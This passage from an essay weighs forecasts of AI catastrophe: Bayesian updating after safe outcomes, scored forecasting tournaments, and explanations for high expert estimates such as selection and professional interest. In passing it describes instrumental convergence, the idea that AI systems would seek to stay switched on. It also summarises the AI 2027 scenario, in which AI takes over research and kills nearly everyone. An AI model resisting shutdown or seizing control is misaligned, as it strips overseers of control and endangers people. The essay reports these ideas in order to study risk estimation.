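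Alexander also shows that a few safe outcomes should change our minds very little when the predicted risk is small. If we think it equally likely that each new step carries a 2% chance of disaster or none at all, three safe steps should lower our confidence in the 2% theory only from 50% to 48.5%. Someone who had predicted disaster with 98% confidence would deserve to lose our trust after the first safe step. Alexander doesn't excuse every repeated warning. If Penny Panic announces before each election that the winners will abolish democracy, her failed predictions count against her, because the danger doesn't grow with each election as it does with each dose.

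Alexander's argument depends on AI being like the drug. Every drug is toxic at some dose, and he thinks it would be surprising if AI never became dangerous. But an AI that can help hackers is dangerous in a much weaker sense than one that could kill a tenth of humanity, and it isn't obvious that progress must eventually lead to the second kind.

Allowing for that doubt changes the result. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the next ten models is catastrophic, and a 5% chance for each of the ten that it is the first catastrophic one. After nine safe models, the chance that any of the ten is catastrophic has fallen from 50% to about 9%, but the chance that the next model is catastrophic has risen from 5% to about 9%. The safe models are therefore reassuring about the whole series, as the sceptic claims, but Alexander is right that they are no reason to stop testing.

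The doctor's warning is still weak, because "we don't know if it's safe" is compatible with any outcome. He would lose no credit for it if the patient survived, so he shouldn't get much if the patient dies. If he had said that each dose had a 5% chance of being fatal, the patient would have known the risk, and someone could eventually have checked the doctor's estimate against what happened to other patients.

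### Forecasts that have come due

Some forecasts about AI can be scored, but they concern its progress rather than its dangers. By mid-2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*). They covered AI benchmarks, renewable energy, nuclear weapons and other subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well overall, and that both groups had underestimated AI progress.

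Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if any extinction estimates deserved weight, the superforecasters' did, because trained forecasters tend to do better than subject experts. The scores from this tournament don't support preferring either the superforecasters or the experts, whose median estimate of extinction risk was eight times as high.

The Institute's current panel seems to be making the same mistake. The Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert substantially underestimates progress. In the nine months to May 2026, the Institute's experts and superforecasters both raised their expectations of AI's impact (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

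Other forecasters have overestimated the speed of progress. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, AI systems take over most AI research during 2027, and in one of the two endings they kill nearly everyone. Progress has so far been slower than in the scenario. Both the most alarmed forecasters and the cautious majority have therefore misjudged its speed.

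Even these questions can be awkward to score. The Institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the American, British or EU authorities would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The suspension didn't count because the models had already been released.

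Correctly predicting how fast AI will improve on benchmarks is weak evidence that a forecaster is right about its dangers. An AI that is better at mathematics or programming could do more harm, but whether it does depends on who controls it, how well the safeguards work and how people respond.

If AI progress is faster than experts expected, their own estimates imply that they should be more worried about catastrophe. The Institute's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Assuming for simplicity that these are the only two possibilities, an expert who raises her estimate of the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 40% should raise her estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 3.6% to 5.2%. But the 2% and 10% are still guesses, and no benchmark can test them.

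### Where the high estimates come from

Fear of blame, the main suspected motive in earlier cases, doesn't explain forecasts of AI catastrophe well. If experts exaggerated to avoid blame for staying silent, their estimates should be lower when they answer anonymously. Saeri and colleagues collected answers anonymously and still got high estimates. AI researchers also expect more criticism for warning of an unlikely catastrophe than of a likely but moderate harm, which should discourage some of them from giving such warnings. A proper test would ask named and anonymous experts the same question.

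The evidence for selection is stronger. If worried people are more likely to enter the field, attend its events and answer its surveys, estimates should be highest in the groups that people most freely choose to join. The responses of the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard University fit this pattern. Before the event, their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the AI researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* lists self-selection as a probable reason for part of the gap, along with slightly different wording and two more years of AI progress. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts who volunteer for such studies may be unusually concerned.

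Safety researchers' views also differ from those of their colleagues. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI were overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. The safety group appears to have had only seven members, because all its published averages are multiples of one-seventh. Most of the group came from a single fellowship. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted took part.

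Differences in knowledge could also explain this gap. Field found that the least worried experts were the least familiar with ideas from safety research. About 63% of all respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Sceptics might worry more if they read more of this research, or they might not read it because they find the danger far-fetched. To find out which, researchers would need to follow people from before they entered the field.

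Selection can also push estimates down. A superforecaster who becomes convinced that AI is likely to kill everyone may give up general forecasting to work on the problem, and the forecasters who remain will give lower estimates on average. People who fear AI may also refuse jobs at companies that build it, which would lower the average estimate among those companies' employees.

Professional interest predicts much the same pattern as selection: people whose salaries depend on the danger should rate it highly, and people who sell AI should play it down. Field's averages fit both explanations, so they can't distinguish between them. It would help to know whether people's estimates change when they change jobs. Professional interest doesn't easily explain the Institute's results, though, because superforecasters generally have no career in AI safety to protect, and they thought a major harm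 event more likely than the experts did.

News coverage does not seem to be driving the estimates. If it were, the public should be at least as alarmed as experts, but the public put the chance of a major harm event at 35%, about half the experts' figure. The media may have more effect on which estimates people hear about. Field contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who puts it near zero. Both estimates are more quotable than the median researcher's 5%. Vivid risks may also come to mind more easily. Saeri and colleagues' experts ranked people's overreliance on AI eighth among their top concerns but only twentieth by severity, and the researchers suggest that salience may be part of the reason.

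The remaining possibility is that the people warning of catastrophe are reasoning well. High stakes justify acting on a low probability, so people who reason this way should often support precautions without thinking that disaster is likely. Responses to Field's survey fit this pattern. About 77% of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Unless different people answered the two questions, at least a fifth must have agreed with both. These views are consistent, because someone can think that a colleague's estimate of 20% is far too high and still believe that a 1% risk justifies substantial precautions.

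Even the lowest of the Institute's figures could justify some precautions. A catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity would mean more than 800 million deaths, so a 0.08% chance of one by 2030 amounts to more than 600,000 deaths on average. If the 0.08% is roughly right, a precaution that removed a hundredth of that risk would save over 6,000 lives on average. This reasoning can explain why many people call for precautions, but not why some of them put the chance of catastrophe at 20% or 50%, because the severity of an event isn't evidence that it will happen.
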